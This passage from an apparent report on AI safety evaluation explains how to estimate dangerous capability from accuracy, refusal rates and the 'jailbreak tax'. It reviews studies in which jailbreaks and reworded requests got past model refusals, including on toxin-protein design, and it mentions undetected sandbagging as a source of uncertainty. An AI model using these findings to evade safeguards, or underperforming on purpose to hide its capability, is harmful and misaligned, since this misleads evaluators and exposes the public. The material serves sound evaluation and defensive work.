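Guessing makes the growth look smaller than it was. The WMDP questions have four options, so a model that answered every question at random would have an effective capability of 0.25. The usual correction subtracts 0.25 from the accuracy and divides the result by 0.75. The Llama models' corrected accuracy doubles with size, from 40% to 80%.

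### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the right answer only if the model is equally good at the requests it accepts and the ones it refuses. Suppose it could do 80 of 100 dangerous tasks and attempts 50. The product is 40 successes. If all 20 tasks that it can't do are among the 50 it attempts, it succeeds at only 30. If it refuses all 20, it succeeds at 50. In general, for rates that add up to more than 1,

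ability + compliance − 1 ≤ success rate ≤ the smaller of the two

Dombrowski and colleagues can't say where in this range their models fall, because they measured accuracy on one set of questions and compliance on another. They acknowledge that the product of the two will be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones.

The product is also wrong if the method that makes the model comply damages its answers. One of the two methods Dombrowski and colleagues used to remove refusals lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points but hardly changed scores on the multiple-choice questions, so the product did not reflect the damage. Jailbreaks can damage answers far more.

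### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this damage for eight jailbreaks. They define the tax as the share of a model's normal performance that a jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (score without the jailbreak − score with it) / score without it

The score with the jailbreak includes only the answers where the jailbreak got past the refusal, so a failed jailbreak doesn't count as a bad answer.

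Instructions for building a bomb are hard to grade, so "The Jailbreak Tax" used questions with known answers. The researchers instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared their answers with those of the original models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. The baseline was a matching set of problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

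One jailbreak cut the 70B Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%, which would take it from 94% to about 8%. Others barely reduced it, so the model had kept its skill when it learned to refuse, and the jailbreak itself caused the loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although some of the jailbreaks got past its refusals more than 99% of the time. Jailbreaks that worked equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so nobody can infer the quality of the answers from the compliance rate.

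The calculation therefore needs a third factor:

success under attack = ability × compliance under attack × quality retained

If a model's ability is 0.8, its compliance rate under a jailbreak is 0.5 and it retains 0.6 of its quality, its success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Leaving out the loss of quality, called the jailbreak tax, gives 0.4. The rate of 0.24 is also below 0.3, the lowest that ability and compliance alone would allow (0.8 + 0.5 − 1), because the jailbreak makes the model fail at tasks it could otherwise do.

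### Measuring ability through a jailbreak

An evaluator with only the protected model might get these same results by jailbreaking it. The model attempts 50 of 100 tasks and completes 24, or 48% of those it attempts. Its real ability is 80%, so if the danger level were 60%, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model was below it.

The evaluator could try to correct for the tax by measuring it on harmless questions, but the tax varies with the task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 12% on questions that mostly require recall and 22% on those that require the most reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task for agents, a few of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Claude Opus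 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbroken score of 48% would correspond to an ability of about 55% with a 12% tax and 80% with a 40% tax.

Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses avoids the problem. An evaluator who can't get one can still treat a jailbroken model's successes as proof of what it can do, but a low score is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Why developers can't rely on the tax

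The evidence is against relying on the tax to protect the public, even though an attacker who gets past the safeguards would receive worse answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the tax was lowest for the most capable model they tested. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

Even the 7.7% is probably more performance than a competent attacker would lose, because it is an average over jailbreaks, most of which no longer get past Anthropic's filters, and an attacker would pick the best one. The strongest jailbreak in the study got past the deployed filters on between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. This agrees with AISI's experience that jailbroken systems answer about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

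Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models lost about as much capability when jailbroken as smaller ones. The two studies tested different sets of attacks, and the kind that reduced capability most in the Nikolić study was not among the 28 that Zhu and colleagues tried. Zhu and colleagues also used the best of ten ways of asking the question for each jailbreak, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would do. They studied only Claude models and used harmless questions, but they are right that a safety case should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

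Blocking every harmful answer would not remove all the risk either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless answers from a safeguarded model can increase another model's dangerous capabilities.

### When ability and refusal rise together

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and computing power. A model can therefore rank higher on safety than its predecessor and still be more dangerous if its safeguards fail.

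In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in biology. They gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin proteins, then used software to check whether each answer was a plausible protein and likely to be toxic. Their "functional harmfulness rate" is the share of requests that produced a protein passing both checks. The rate rests on computer predictions, since they made none of the proteins.

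Across all 32 models, refusal rate was a poor guide to safety because it had almost no relationship with harmfulness rate (a rank correlation of −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). Five models refused more than 90% of requests and produced almost nothing harmful. Among the other 27, models that refused more also tended to produce more harmful designs (a correlation of +0.47).

Quan and colleagues' explanation is that models with more biological skill refuse more often, but also succeed more often when they comply. As a measure of skill, they used the share of requests that produced a sequence of acceptable length, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the harmfulness rate. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a refused request produces no sequence and every harmful design must have an acceptable length. Dividing the harmfulness rate by the share of requests the model did not refuse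 gives a fairer picture of skill, as in the last column here:

| Model | Refused | Harmfulness rate | Rate on requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 24.4% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 0.3% | 12%, from about 16 answers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0.0% | Unknown |

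GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 look equally harmful overall, but GPT-5.2 succeeded much more often when it didn't refuse. If its refusals stopped working, and the requests it had refused were no harder than the rest, its harmfulness rate would rise to about 42%. DeepSeek-V3's rate would stay the same because it refused nothing. Mistral Small also refused nothing, and was less harmful only because it was bad at the task. A later version that was better at the task could be as harmful as DeepSeek-V3 with no change in its refusal rate.

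A high refusal rate reveals little about what a model can do. GPT-5's harmfulness rate was 0.3% on the original requests, but 52% on 50 of them that Quan and colleagues reworded. With so few requests, the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 65%, but even 39% is far above 0.3%. Someone relying on the original requests would have classed GPT-5 as a model with strong refusal, when it was a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

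The link between ability and refusal doesn't always hold, and AISI found only a weak link between ability and resistance to attack. Evaluators should therefore measure both ability and resistance for each new model instead of estimating one from the other.

### A minimum report

Readers can place a model in one of the four cases only if the developer publishes both results and explains how it got them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives developers a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For safeguards, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate of wrongful refusals.

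Testers need a suitable version of the model for each result. SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also asks developers for a version without filters or safety training.

Some details could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) asks researchers to name the models they tested without drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones. Bowen and colleagues would let developers keep exact scores from the public, as long as they say whether a model crossed a danger threshold and give the full results to a government institute, which could publish a summary. That is a reasonable compromise, but readers told only that a model scored below a 60% threshold can't tell whether it scored 10% or 59%.

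The full report need not be long. For an imaginary model with the figures from the worked example, it might contain the following, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions tested | For capability, a helpful-only copy that scores within a point of the final model on harmless tasks. For safeguards, the public product on a stated date, with every filter on |
| Elicitation effort | Twenty person-weeks, two scaffolds, 50 million tokens per task, one attempt at each task and no fine-tuning. Scores were still rising at the token limit |
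| Refusals | 2 of 100 tasks in the capability test. With safeguards on, 97 of 100 plain dangerous requests and 4 of 100 legitimate ones |
| Capability result | 80 of 100 tasks completed (71–87%), or 82 if the model could have done the two it refused |
| Safeguard result | Experts spent 40 hours developing 30 attacks and chose the best one on separate requests. With it, the system attempted 50 of the 100 tasks (40–60%) and completed 24 (17–33%) |
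| Other uncertainty | The ranges allow for chance, but not for better elicitation, undetected sandbagging or attacks that nobody tried |

The evaluator counted the 24 successes directly, which is better than multiplying three rates because it requires no assumption about which tasks the model refuses or how much the jailbreak damages its answers.

The model is dangerous by the 2025 case study's limits of 60% and 20%. A developer that had tested only plain requests might have released it as a hosted product, because it refuses 97% of them. But it attempted half of the tasks under attack, so the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve.
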